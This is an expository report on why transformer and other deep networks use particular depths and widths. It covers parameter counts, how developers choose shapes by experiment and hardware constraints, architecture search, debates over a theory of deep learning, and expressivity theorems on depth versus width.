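# Why Particular Depths and Widths Work in Deep Networks, and What Can Be Explained

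## Depth, width and the questions they raise

An artificial neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might encode the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and the output might give a probability for every possible label or next word. The calculation runs in stages called layers, each of which works on the list that the previous layer produced. A deep network has many layers. Its depth is the number of layers, and its width is how many numbers each layer passes to the next. GPT-3, the language model that Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. Designers choose such figures mostly by experiment, which doesn't explain why they work.

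### Layers, parameters, training and loss

The smallest part of a network is the neuron. Kutyniok (2022), in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as a function that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, subtracts a constant b (the bias) and puts the result through a fixed nonlinear function ρ:

f(x) = ρ(x₁w₁ + … + xₙwₙ − b)

The most widely used ρ leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron that computes ρ(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) therefore turns the input (3, 2) into 3 and the input (1, 2) into 0.

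A layer is a row of neurons that each take the same list of inputs and produce one number. Its weights form a matrix, so a layer that maps m numbers to m numbers has m² weights. Without the nonlinear function, a hundred layers could compute nothing that a single layer could not, because multiplying by one matrix and then by another is the same as multiplying once by their product.

The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Designers fix the depth, the width and ρ in advance, and training sets the parameters, starting from random values. A program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss. It then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with a new batch. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, and most large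 models are trained with refinements of it. Afterwards, engineers measure the network's performance on examples kept out of training.

In a language model the examples are stretches of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at one position is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.61. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, average this loss over all the tokens in a passage, as do most studies that compare shapes. A drop of 0.05 nats in the average means that the typical probability on the correct token has risen by about 5 per cent of its former value.

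### What a transformer layer does

Nearly all large language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer's output does not replace its input. It adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the design in a way that makes this plain. A lookup table, the embedding, first gives each token in the text a vector of m numbers. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer then makes two additions to it:

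h = x + Attention(x)

x′ = h + FeedForward(h)

Attention is the part that moves information between positions. At each position it computes a query vector, and at that position and every earlier one a key vector and a value vector. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value goes into a weighted sum, and a last matrix converts the sum into m numbers that join the stream. The feed-forward part works at each position separately: it expands the m numbers into a longer list, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to m numbers. (Most designs also rescale the stream before each part takes it in.)

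After the last layer, the stream at a position is the original embedding plus everything the layers added. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts this sum into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

The stream itself does no processing, but even a transformer with no layers makes predictions. Elhage and colleagues explain that such a model can use only the current token, so the best it can do is reproduce how often one token follows another, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Each layer adjusts that first guess. Depth sets how many times the guess is adjusted, and width sets how many numbers hold everything one layer passes to the next.

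Elhage and colleagues count the attention part and the feed-forward part as separate layers. This report follows the usual convention of counting the two together as one layer, also known as a transformer block. GPT-3's 96 layers therefore make 192 additions to the stream.

### Counting the parameters

Depth and width determine the size of a standard transformer. We write m for width and ℓ for depth, as Liu and Gore (2026) do in *Neural Scaling Universality*.

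Attention needs four matrices, one each for queries, keys and values and one for the output. In the standard design each is m by m, which makes 4m² parameters. The number of attention heads, the parallel units into which designers split this work, does not matter to the count: GPT-3 has 96 heads of 128 numbers each, and 96 × 128 is again 12,288. The feed-forward part has two matrices. The intermediate list is normally four times as long as the stream, so one matrix is m by 4m and the other 4m by m, and together they hold 8m² parameters. One layer therefore has 12m², and the whole network has

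N ≈ 12m²ℓ

Kaplan and colleagues give the more general form 2mℓ(2a + f), where a is the width inside attention and f is the length of the intermediate list. Setting a = m and f = 4m gives the constant 12. Other proportions change the constant; doubling f, for instance, makes it 20. Both formulas leave out biases and embeddings.

For GPT-3, 12 × 12,288² gives about 1.81 billion parameters per layer, or 173.9 billion across 96 layers. Brown and colleagues report a total of 175.0 billion. If the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, as in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the embedding would account for about 0.6 billion of the difference. That is a negligible share of GPT-3's parameters, but the share is larger in small models. The smallest GPT-3 model has 12 layers and a width of 768, so the formula gives 85 million parameters, while the stated total is 125 million. Embeddings make up nearly all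 of the missing third. Kaplan and colleagues found much cleaner trends when they left embeddings out of N, and comparisons of shape depend on whether N includes them.

N grows with the square of the width but only in proportion to the depth, so doubling the width adds as many parameters as quadrupling the depth. Networks with very different shapes can therefore have the same N. The table compares GPT-3 with two hypothetical networks that have exactly the same N. The aspect ratio is width divided by depth, m/ℓ.

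| Shape | Width (m) | Depth (ℓ) | Aspect ratio (m/ℓ) | 12m²ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 96 | 128 | 173.9 billion |
| Wider and shallower | 24,576 | 24 | 1,024 | 173.9 billion |
| Narrower and deeper | 6,144 | 384 | 16 | 173.9 billion |

The three networks would also need about the same amount of computation to run. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that processing one token takes roughly 2N additions and multiplications, which is 348 billion here, plus a term for attention that is small at GPT-3's size. The shallow network does this arithmetic in 24 large successive steps, while the deep one uses 384 small ones. Real models stay well inside this range of shapes. The eight in the GPT-3 family have aspect ratios between about 43 and 129.

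### Four questions in one

The question "Why does this network work?" can mean at least four things, and answering one often doesn't answer the others. A test item from Brown and colleagues helps distinguish them. The text is "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend", and the correct continuation is "Bob".

One question is whether any setting of the parameters lets a network of this depth and width complete such sentences correctly. A transformer with no layers cannot do so, whatever its width, because at the last position it has access only to the word "friend". It needs at least one attention step to bring "Bob" to that position. Arguments like this concern expressivity, or what a network's shape makes possible. They can be proofs, but they do not show that anyone could find the right setting.

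A network may have an excellent setting of its weights that training never finds, because gradient descent starts from random values and moves by small local steps. Whether training finds it depends on the starting values, the step size and how the layers connect, as well as on the network's depth and width.

Another question is why, when two shapes both train, one reaches a lower loss than the other at the same N. This is what people usually want to know when they ask "why 96 layers?" For GPT-3, part of the answer is that Brown and colleagues chose the exact dimensions to spread the model efficiently over their processors. They relied on earlier evidence that the loss was not very sensitive to those dimensions.

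Finally, a question may be about a single output, such as which steps in the trained network raised the probability of "Bob" above that of "Alice". GPT-3 got 86.4 per cent of the passages in this test right when the prompt included worked examples. That figure is good evidence of performance, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how the network arrived at any one answer.

Mathematicians make similar distinctions. Kutyniok bounds a trained network's total error by the sum of three parts. The approximation error is what remains even with the best parameters the architecture allows. The optimisation error is how far training fell short of the best result it could have achieved on the training data. The generalisation error reflects the gap between performance on the training data and performance on data in general. Kutyniok's survey treats explainability separately, as the study of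 how a trained network reaches its decisions.

Comparing two shapes by their total error does not show which term of the sum differs. If engineers trained the 24-layer network in the table and it came out worse than GPT-3, they could not tell from that result alone whether the shallow shape has no good setting, has one that training missed, or fits its training text well but new text badly. Many published comparisons of depth and width have this ambiguity and need additional experiments to remove it.

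### Opacity, and what kind of obstacle it is

A single output can be puzzling even though people built the network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students understand those lines well. After training, the same network consists of millions of weights. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, similarly say that the training procedure is transparent, but that the trained network is too large for anyone to survey, even though each of its numbers can be inspected.

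The standard philosophical term for this condition, epistemic opacity, comes from work on computer simulation. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the steps that bear on why the result deserves belief. The process is essentially opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being they are. GPT-3's arithmetic seems to qualify easily, because someone checking one operation per second would need about 11,000 years to check the operations for a single token.

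That definition depends heavily on what counts as "relevant", though. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to count. If a short description captured everything that mattered about how the network chose "Bob", most of those 11,000 years would be irrelevant. Whether such descriptions exist is partly an empirical question, and philosophers also disagree about how far understanding depends on them.

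Florian Boge, another philosopher, distinguishes two dimensions of opacity in deep networks, which Doboszewski and Elder (2026) summarise in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* as how a network learns and what it learns. A researcher might have a good theory of how gradient descent lowers the loss and still not know whether the trained network picks "Bob" because the name came after "friends with", because "Alice" is already the subject of the sentence, or for some reason that is hard to describe in English. Doboszewski and Elder also report Anders Søgaard's distinction between not knowing why an input led to an output and not knowing why the parameters have the values they have. Why the network picks "Bob" is a question of Søgaard's first kind. Boge's "what" is broader, since it covers whatever the network has learned from its data.

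*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that "opacity" is the wrong word because nothing about the learning process is hidden. Researchers know the architecture, data, objective and update rule, and they can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value during training. The paper identifies complexity as the obstacle instead. This is only a small disagreement with Humphreys, who also traces opacity to calculations too fast and complex for people to follow, not to secrecy. But it corrects the common picture of the black box as something sealed.

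A complete record of training would also help less than one might hope. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens amount to about 94,000 updates at the batch size Brown and colleagues list. Each update can change all 175 billion parameters, so a full log of the weights would contain about 16 quadrillion numbers. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg describing the same difficulty with a glass of water. A computer that tracked every molecule would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody would know how to find turbulence or temperature in it.

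How much of the record we need depends on which of the four questions we are asking. The average loss over many millions of tokens may be enough to compare two shapes, but to explain "Bob" we have to find the steps that mattered among 348 billion operations for each token of the sentence.

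## Why layer counts and widths are chosen by experiment

No known formula takes a dataset and a budget and returns the best depth and width for a language model. Developers try different values, mostly on small models, and often decide by cost when the trials don't settle a choice. "These choices are often made by trial and error in practice," the mathematician Boris Hanin said in Quanta Magazine's *Foundations Built for a General Theory of Neural Networks* (2019). The trials have since become more systematic. A developer now typically starts from an earlier model, trains small variants of it, extrapolates the results to full size, and rounds the numbers to suit the hardware.

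### From an old model to a new one

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, took its depth and width from an earlier model. According to Shaowei Liu, an infrastructure engineer at the company, the team tested many variants of the architecture before training K2, and the best only matched the design of DeepSeek-V3, an open model from another Chinese company. The team was already making major changes to the training algorithm and the number of parameters, and didn't want to add an unproven design. So K2 kept V3's 61 layers and width of 7,168.

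K2 and V3 are both mixture-of-experts models. In most of their layers, many small feed-forward networks (the experts) replace the single large one, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. K2 has 384 routed experts in such a layer and uses eight for each token. Depth and width therefore don't determine the parameter count on their own. K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters and V3 has 671 billion, at the same depth and width, so the formula N ≈ 12m²ℓ for dense transformers doesn't predict either total.

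The Kimi Team used small trials to choose the number of experts in its K2 model. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes runs that held the active parameters fixed while the total number of experts rose. The team fitted a curve of loss against computation for each ratio of total to active experts. At a ratio of 48, which K2 uses, a model needed 1.69 times less computation to reach a validation loss of 1.5 than at a ratio of 8. Developers can compare depths and widths in the same way, by training each candidate at several sizes, fitting a curve to the results, and extending the curves to the final model's computation budget.

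Researchers often have to extend such curves far beyond the models they measured. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using at most 10²² arithmetic operations on each. Meta's researchers then extended the trend to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations they planned for the final model, 3,800 times as many. The trend pointed to 402 billion parameters, and they built a model with 405 billion.

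That calculation gave them the parameter count, N, but not the width or depth. They picked a width of 16,384, at which one layer holds about 3.2 billion parameters, so the target size requires about 126 layers. At half that width, it would have required around 500.

Extrapolation also assumes that the candidates keep the same ranking at full size and that no new problems appear. The Kimi team encountered such a problem in a medium-sized trial with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active. Attention scores rose past 1,000, which can ruin a training run, and the team had to invent a rule that shrinks the relevant weights when a score exceeds a limit. The problem came from the new training algorithm and was unrelated to the model's shape, but the episode helps explain Liu's caution about changing a third thing.

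### What the hardware rewards

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most developers train these models, multiply large matrices in blocks of fixed size. If a block is 128 columns wide, a width of 7,168 fills exactly 56 blocks. A width of 7,200 needs 57, and the last one is three-quarters empty but takes as long to process as a full one. Designers therefore favour widths divisible by large powers of two, and every width in the table below is a multiple of 1,024.

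A large model also has to fit into memory. During training, the Kimi team stored two bytes for each parameter of K2 and four more for its gradient (the number that determines which way training adjusts the parameter). That comes to about 6 terabytes, far more than any one GPU can hold, so the team spread each copy of the model over 256 GPUs. It divided the experts into 16 groups and used pipeline parallelism to divide the layers into 16 successive stages.

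A pipeline runs at the speed of its slowest stage, so engineers prefer layer counts that give every stage the same amount of work. This is why the largest Llama 3 has 126 layers. Dividing 128 layers among 16 stages would put eight in each, but the first stage also handles the embedding and the last also computes the final scores for each token, so Meta's engineers removed one layer from each of those two stages. They chose 126 to balance the workload, without experimental evidence that 126 layers predict text better than 128. Stages don't have to be equal, though. K2's 61 layers do not divide evenly by 16, but its developers still trained it in 16 stages.

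Depth also causes delays that no arrangement of chips can remove. Many GPUs can work on one wide layer at once, but a layer can't start on a token until the layer below has finished with it. In a pipeline, the last stage waits while the first batch of text passes through the earlier stages. If engineers split each batch into M pieces and send them through p stages on the simplest schedule, each stage is idle for a fraction (p − 1)/(M + p − 1) of the time. With 16 stages and 64 pieces, that is 19 per cent, though better schedules reduce it. When the finished model writes text, each new token has to pass through all the layers before the next one can begin.

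Developers weigh added computation and memory traffic against loss. V3 has 128 attention heads per layer. In K2's small trials, doubling the heads lowered the validation loss by only 0.5 to 1.2 per cent. On a text of 128,000 tokens, going from 64 heads to 128 would have raised the computation needed to run K2 by 83 per cent, so the team chose 64. Liu calculated that the additional experts made each GPU read about 2.5 gigabytes more from memory for each step of generating text, and that halving the heads saved about 5 gigabytes. Liu lists four settings in which K2 differs from V3, and depth and width are not among them.

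### The shapes of released models

The figures for the two GLM models, which Zhipu AI developed with Tsinghua University, come from Lockwood's technical notes, *GLM-5*. These figures exclude one auxiliary layer that predicts tokens beyond the next one. All the models from DeepSeek-V3 onwards are mixtures of experts.

| Model | Year | Depth (ℓ) | Width (m) | Aspect ratio (m/ℓ) | Total parameters |
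|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 96 | 12,288 | 128 | 175 billion |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 80 | 8,192 | 102 | 70 billion |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 126 | 16,384 | 130 | 405 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 61 | 7,168 | 118 | 671 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 61 | 7,168 | 118 | 1.04 trillion |
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | 92 | 5,120 | 56 | 355 billion |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 78 | 6,144 | 79 | 744 billion |
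| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 93 | 7,168 | 77 | 2.8 trillion |

Kimi K3 is narrower than GPT-3 and has three fewer layers, but it has 16 times as many parameters because nearly all the additional parameters are in its experts.

The developers have given little justification for these shapes. Brown and colleagues cited the layout of their processors and earlier evidence that shape mattered little. Meta explained the total size of its largest Llama 3 and the two missing layers, but gave no reason for the 80 layers and width of 8,192 in the 70B model. K2's developers followed V3. DeepSeek's report on V3 states its layer count and width without explanation, and nobody has publicly justified them.

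GLM-4.5 is the exception. Its developers write that they made it narrower and deeper than V3 and K2 because they had found that deeper models reasoned better. This reason is at least about what depth does for a model, though it reports an observation without explaining it. But GLM-5, the next in the series, has 14 fewer layers and is wider. Communication between chips may have been part of the reason, since every mixture-of-experts layer has to send tokens to the chips that hold their experts and collect the results.

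Moonshot did the opposite from K2 to K3, keeping the width at 7,168 and adding 32 layers. Neither the announcement (Kimi, 2026) nor Kimi's model card gives a reason. The card lists 69 layers with a less compute-intensive kind of attention and 24 with a fuller kind. Those numbers fit 23 repeats of a four-layer pattern plus one extra layer, so the pattern probably limited which depths were convenient. K3 also connects its layers in a new way, which may have affected how much it could benefit from the added depth. Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that its successor, K3.1 Pro, changed the attention in 24 layers and kept the total at 93.

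K3 and GLM-5 reached nearly the same aspect ratio, 77 and 79, one from a higher value and the other from a lower one. They may have converged on a good value, but it could as easily be chance, because two models are very little evidence and the dense models in the table have much higher ratios.

The table also omits the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because the companies do not disclose those models' depth or width. The missing models include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, the two that Kimi ranked above K3 at K3's release. Anyone looking for a pattern in successful shapes therefore lacks data on many of the most capable models.

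### Letting a program search

In neural architecture search, a program finds a network's shape by trial and error. A search space defines which networks the program may consider, and a selection rule scores them.

*“No Free Lunch” in Neural Architectures* (Chen, Huang and Wang, 2023) uses a set of networks small enough to search completely. Each network repeats a small building block called a cell, which has four points and six possible connections between them. Each connection can be an ordinary layer, a shortcut that copies its input unchanged, or nothing, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible cells. Adding one point would give ten connections and 59,049 cells. Most searches can therefore train only a fraction of their candidates, and they usually choose among them by accuracy on images or text kept out of training.

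Chen and colleagues trained all 729 networks on a set of small images and measured the final training loss, the time taken to reach 50 per cent training accuracy, and the gap between test loss and training loss. Unlike the table above, they used "width" for the number of separate paths through a cell and "depth" for the average number of layers on a path. They compared rankings with a coefficient that is +1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Deeper cells fitted the training images better, with a coefficient of −0.87 between depth and final training loss, but they took longer to reach 50 per cent accuracy (0.64) and had a larger gap (0.39). More paths went with faster learning (−0.69) and a smaller gap (−0.41).

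So the best shape depended on the measure. A search that scores networks early in training tends to pick those that learn quickly, and Chen and colleagues use this to explain why several popular search methods kept choosing the widest and shallowest cells available. Those methods saved time by letting many candidates share one set of half-trained weights. The networks in the experiment were very different from a 93-layer transformer, but the result of any search still depends on how it scores the candidates.

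Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le of Google published EfficientNet, a family of image networks, in 2019. They used a search program to design a small base network, then enlarged it by multiplying its depth by α^φ, its width by β^φ and the side length of its input images by γ^φ, where φ sets how much bigger the new network should be. Computation grows in proportion to depth but with the square of the width and of the side length, so they required α · β² · γ² ≈ 2 to make each increase of φ by one roughly double the computation. This reasoning explains the constraint but not the individual values, α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15, which were chosen because they scored best in trials on the base network.

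Elaborate search programs also turned out to deserve limited credit for the good networks they found. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar picked networks at random from the same search spaces that leading methods used. On a standard language task and a standard image task, random picking was competitive with those methods and beat one of the best known. Much of the networks' quality evidently came from the search space, which people had designed.

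Since 2025, AI agents have been able to propose candidates as well as test them, so the search space no longer needs to be a fixed list. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025) describes ASI-Arch, a group of language-model agents that wrote, trained and scored new kinds of attention layer. They ran 1,773 experiments and produced 106 designs that the researchers considered better than existing ones. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent edits the training program of a small language model, runs it for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the loss on held-out text is lower. The agent can change anything in the program, including depth and width. The five-minute limit strongly favours networks that learn fast on the particular GPU used, which is the same bias that Chen and colleagues described.

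Any search method ranks networks by total error, and such a ranking doesn't show why the top network performed best. Chen and colleagues could separate the possible explanations only because they measured more than a final score for each of the 729 networks. A search's result also holds only for the candidate networks, data and training time it used, so a developer who changes any of them has to search again.

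### Why theory has played a small part

Design choices interact, which makes it hard for theorists to improve on experiment. The best learning rate (the size of each training step) usually falls as width grows, so comparing two widths at the same learning rate can favour the wrong width. Ten choices with five options each give nearly ten million combinations, and a theorem that holds nine of the choices fixed covers very few of them.

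Data are a deeper obstacle. Simon and colleagues cite David Wolpert's theorem that no single learning strategy can generalise on completely arbitrary data. Any proof that one shape is best must therefore assume something about the data, and nobody has a full mathematical description of natural text or images. To show the difficulty, Simon and colleagues suggest trying to write down a function that tells cats from dogs given only the pixels, and people invented deep learning because they couldn't write such functions.

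Experiments on neural networks are also quick by the standards of most sciences. Proofs take longer and often give worst-case bounds, while a designer wants to know what will happen in an ordinary case. K2's developers, for example, were weighing a difference in loss of about one per cent. A bound that is loose by a factor of two is too imprecise to help with that choice, but a few small training runs can help.

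Theory can sometimes reduce the computation needed for testing. Chen and colleagues describe search methods that score a network before training, using quantities from mathematical work on very wide networks. These scores correlate well with accuracy after training, so a program can discard weak candidates early. Theory has also produced rules for transferring a learning rate from a narrow model to a wide one. In both cases, the developer still chooses the depth and width by comparing results.

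### Alchemy, steam engines and a theory of learning

Researchers disagree about whether this is a passing stage. The best-known exchange took place in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at the field's main conference for work he had done with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. He told the audience that machine learning had become alchemy. He conceded that alchemists had made real advances in metals, glass and medicines, but said they had theories that were badly wrong. He said methods that nobody understands might be good enough for sharing photos, but he wanted systems that affect health care or public debate to rest on knowledge that people could check, built up from simple experiments and simple theorems.

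Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied within days and called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions normally come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also complained that researchers had lost time by neglecting neural networks for more than a decade, partly because the methods lacked theoretical guarantees.

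Despite the tone of their disagreement, neither believed that theory explained current practice. They differed on how much that matters. Hanin also used the steam engine as an example, but argued that although good engineering gave people trains, they needed theory to reach the moon. The history is consistent with both views, because it shows that theory can come late but not that it will come for neural networks.

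Simon and colleagues accept much of Rahimi's description, writing in April 2026 that the training of large models "remains more alchemy than science". But they argue that the beginnings of a theory, which they call learning mechanics, are now visible. It would predict the overall behaviour of training, as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They offer five lines of evidence.

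Theorists can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly. A deep network without its nonlinear function is no more powerful than one layer, but its training has much in common with that of real networks. Solutions for certain starting conditions show that it learns the strongest patterns in the data first, and that greater depth strengthens this tendency. Other results come from treating networks as infinitely wide, so that the behaviour of single neurons averages out and the equations for the whole population become manageable.

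The third line consists of simple laws that researchers found by measurement. The most familiar are the scaling laws for loss. Another describes how sharply the loss curves around the network's current weights. When training uses all the data at every step with learning rate η, this curvature typically climbs to about 2/η and stays there. Theory partly explains why. The fourth line is the work on hyperparameters that produced the learning-rate rules mentioned above.

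Finally, networks with quite different architectures often produce similar results. Image generators, for example, can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. If such agreement is common, a theory may not need to treat every architecture separately.

Simon and colleagues describe a common belief among theorists, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis. It holds that a real network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, much as a weather model approximates the atmosphere with a grid of points. Adding layers and width is like using a finer grid. On this view, no depth, whether 96 layers or any other, is special in itself, and a designer chooses how much error to accept in exchange for less computation. The hypothesis is unproven. It would be false if being finite gave networks a general benefit that they couldn't get in any other way.

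Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. Some critics complain that decades of effort have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are a recent object of study, that many more people now work on them, and that other sciences took decades as well. They answer the complaint that theorists understand only toy systems by arguing that partial theories already help, citing the learning-rate rules and some newer training algorithms. They agree that the field needs a theory of data, but think it needs a theory of networks too. They see critics who care only about how a model behaves as a whole as working at a different level, much as psychologists do compared with physicists.

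The reply about partial theories is the strongest because developers have tested it, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. A rule for transferring a learning rate from one width to another does not determine which width to use, and according to the paper, no theory can yet reliably predict how fast loss falls as models grow.

A further objection is that AI will work all this out before people do. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that human experts will make the breakthroughs together with AI, and they add that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand. AI systems have already taken over some of the engineering. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work optimising low-level GPU programs. Such progress could speed up theory, but it could also make trials so cheap that developers have even less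 reason to wait for a theory.

Simon and colleagues expect major progress within ten years on a list of open problems. One problem is whether theory can eliminate every hyperparameter or whether some are irreducible. They count depth and width among the hyperparameters and do not predict the answer.

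## What a network of given depth and width can compute

Theorists have made the most progress on expressivity, which is what a network of a given depth and width can compute with the best possible parameters. Their theorems don't depend on the chips or the training method.

### One wide layer or many narrow ones

In the late 1980s George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi, Kurt Hornik and others proved versions of the universal approximation theorem. Under this theorem, a network with one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) can approximate any continuous function to within any margin of error everywhere in a bounded region, provided the layer is wide enough and its nonlinear function ρ is not a polynomial. For example, if the network has a single input and ρ is the commonly used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, each neuron adds one bend to a straight line, and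 a line with enough bends can closely follow any continuous curve. Polynomials fail because adding neurons doesn't raise the degree of the output, so a network with a cubic ρ can only compute polynomials of degree three or less.

A deep enough network can approximate continuous functions with a fixed width instead. Hanin and Sellke (2017), in *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width*, proved that the smallest sufficient width for ReLU networks with d inputs and one output is exactly d + 1. At width d or below, some continuous functions can't be approximated at any depth. For example, when d = 1, every layer of a width-1 network computes a monotone function, one that never rises in one place and falls in another. Composing monotone functions gives another monotone function, so the network can't approximate a function that rises and then falls. With two neurons in each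 layer, it can. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) extends the lower bound on width to every continuous monotone ρ.

The exact minimum width depends on how one measures error and which inputs one allows. Hanin and Sellke required a small error at every point. Park, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation*, required only a small average error over inputs of any size, and found a minimum of max{d + 1, e} for networks with d inputs and e outputs. Kim, Min and Park (2023), in *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain*, showed that the minimum drops to max{d, e, 2} when the inputs all lie between 0 and 1. For ten inputs and one output, the three results give minimum widths of 11, 11 and 10.

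None of this helps much in choosing a network's depth and width. The theorem for one wide layer doesn't give the width, and general estimates of network size are large. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, estimate that d inputs and an error of ε require on the order of (1/ε)^d parameters, which is about ten billion for ten inputs and an error of 0.1. Hanin and Sellke estimate the depth their narrow networks need, but their estimate depends on how fast the target function can change, which nobody knows for a function that predicts the next word of a sentence.

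A network needs the minimum width only to approximate every continuous function of its input, and hardly any of those functions are of interest. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a plain network would need a width of 150,529 to do this for such photographs. The theorems also don't show that training would find the right weights.

### Folding a line ten times

Since both extremes are universal, the useful comparison is what each one costs. Matus Telgarsky found a function that is cheap for a deep network and extremely expensive for a shallow one. It starts from a tent shape on the interval from 0 to 1, which two ReLU units can draw:

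t(x) = 2ρ(x) − 4ρ(x − ½)

The graph of t rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. As x crosses the left half of the interval, t(x) covers the whole interval, so the graph of t(t(x)) has a complete tent over that half. It has another over the right half. That makes four straight pieces, and each further application of t doubles the number, so k applications give 2^k pieces.

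A network that does this ten times needs ten hidden layers of two units, or 20 units, and its graph has 1,024 pieces. With one hidden layer, each unit can add only one bend, so n units give at most n + 1 pieces and the same graph takes at least 1,023 units. The deep network has 61 parameters, including weights and biases, while the one-layer network needs at least 3,070.

A shallow network might still come close without reproducing every bend. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, ruled this out with a counting argument. Adding two functions at most adds their numbers of pieces, while feeding one into the other can multiply them. A network with ℓ layers of m ReLU units therefore has at most (2m)^ℓ pieces, with the width in the base and the depth in the exponent. Then take 2^k evenly spaced points labelled 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A graph with few pieces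 crosses the threshold between the two answers only a few times, and between crossings its answer stays the same while the correct label keeps switching. For k = 43, two layers of 524,288 units each still get at least a sixth of the points wrong. A network of 86 layers with two units each gets them all right. (Telgarsky counts two layers per tent.)

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended the result to many other kinds of unit and to the average gap between two functions. For every k there is a network of 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no network with at most k layers and 2^k units can approximate to within an average error of 1/64. At k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, and no network with at most 20 layers and about a million units can approximate it that closely. At k = 10, the theorem shows no saving in units, because the deep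 network has 3,012 and the bound covers only shallow networks with up to 1,024.

The tent function is also sensitive to its slopes. *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019) considers the same network with slopes of 1 instead of 2. The tent then reaches only ½, and applying the function again changes nothing, so a thousand layers produce the same two pieces as one. With slopes of 2, the graph becomes so steep after ten applications that moving the input by a thousandth can change the output from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly classes Telgarsky's result as a lower bound on approximation, not a theorem about optimisation.

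### Whether real tasks are built from small parts

A function with a thousand identical peaks is rarely useful, so the separation matters in practice only if useful tasks have something in common with it. Danhofer and colleagues argue that they do. They call a function compositionally sparse if it breaks down into parts that each take only a few inputs, and the number of parts grows at most polynomially with the number of inputs.

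Suppose a function of eight variables combines them in pairs, combines the four results in pairs, and then combines the last two. It has seven parts with two inputs each. A deep network can use a separate small group of neurons for each part, while a network with a single hidden layer has to handle all eight variables at once. To approximate the function to within an error of ε, the shallow network needs on the order of (1/ε)⁸ parameters in the worst case, and the deep one needs on the order of 8(1/ε)². At ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, that is 100 million parameters for the shallow network and 800 for the deep one.

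Danhofer and colleagues also prove that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. The proof is that any such calculation can run on a circuit with polynomially many gates, and each gate is a part with few inputs. So the account requires only that recognising a cat or predicting a word can be done in polynomial time, which seems a safe enough assumption.

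An assumption this mild is of little use to a designer. The circuit's depth may grow with the size of the problem, so the theorem gives no reason to expect 90 steps instead of 90,000. The saving also requires a network whose connections follow the parts, and nobody knows what the parts of next-word prediction are. Training can't be relied on to find them either. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in 1986 that if one-way functions exist, no fast algorithm can learn every small circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs. One-way functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them.

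Danhofer and colleagues stress this limit, but reply that many structured kinds of function are learnable, and that text which spells out intermediate steps may make others learnable too. They also discuss rival explanations, such as the idea that real data lie close to a surface of few dimensions, which would make the large number of inputs misleading. They list as an open question why transformers need several layers at all. Only experiments can settle whether the layers of trained language models actually form compositions of this sort.

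### Transformers as shallow circuits

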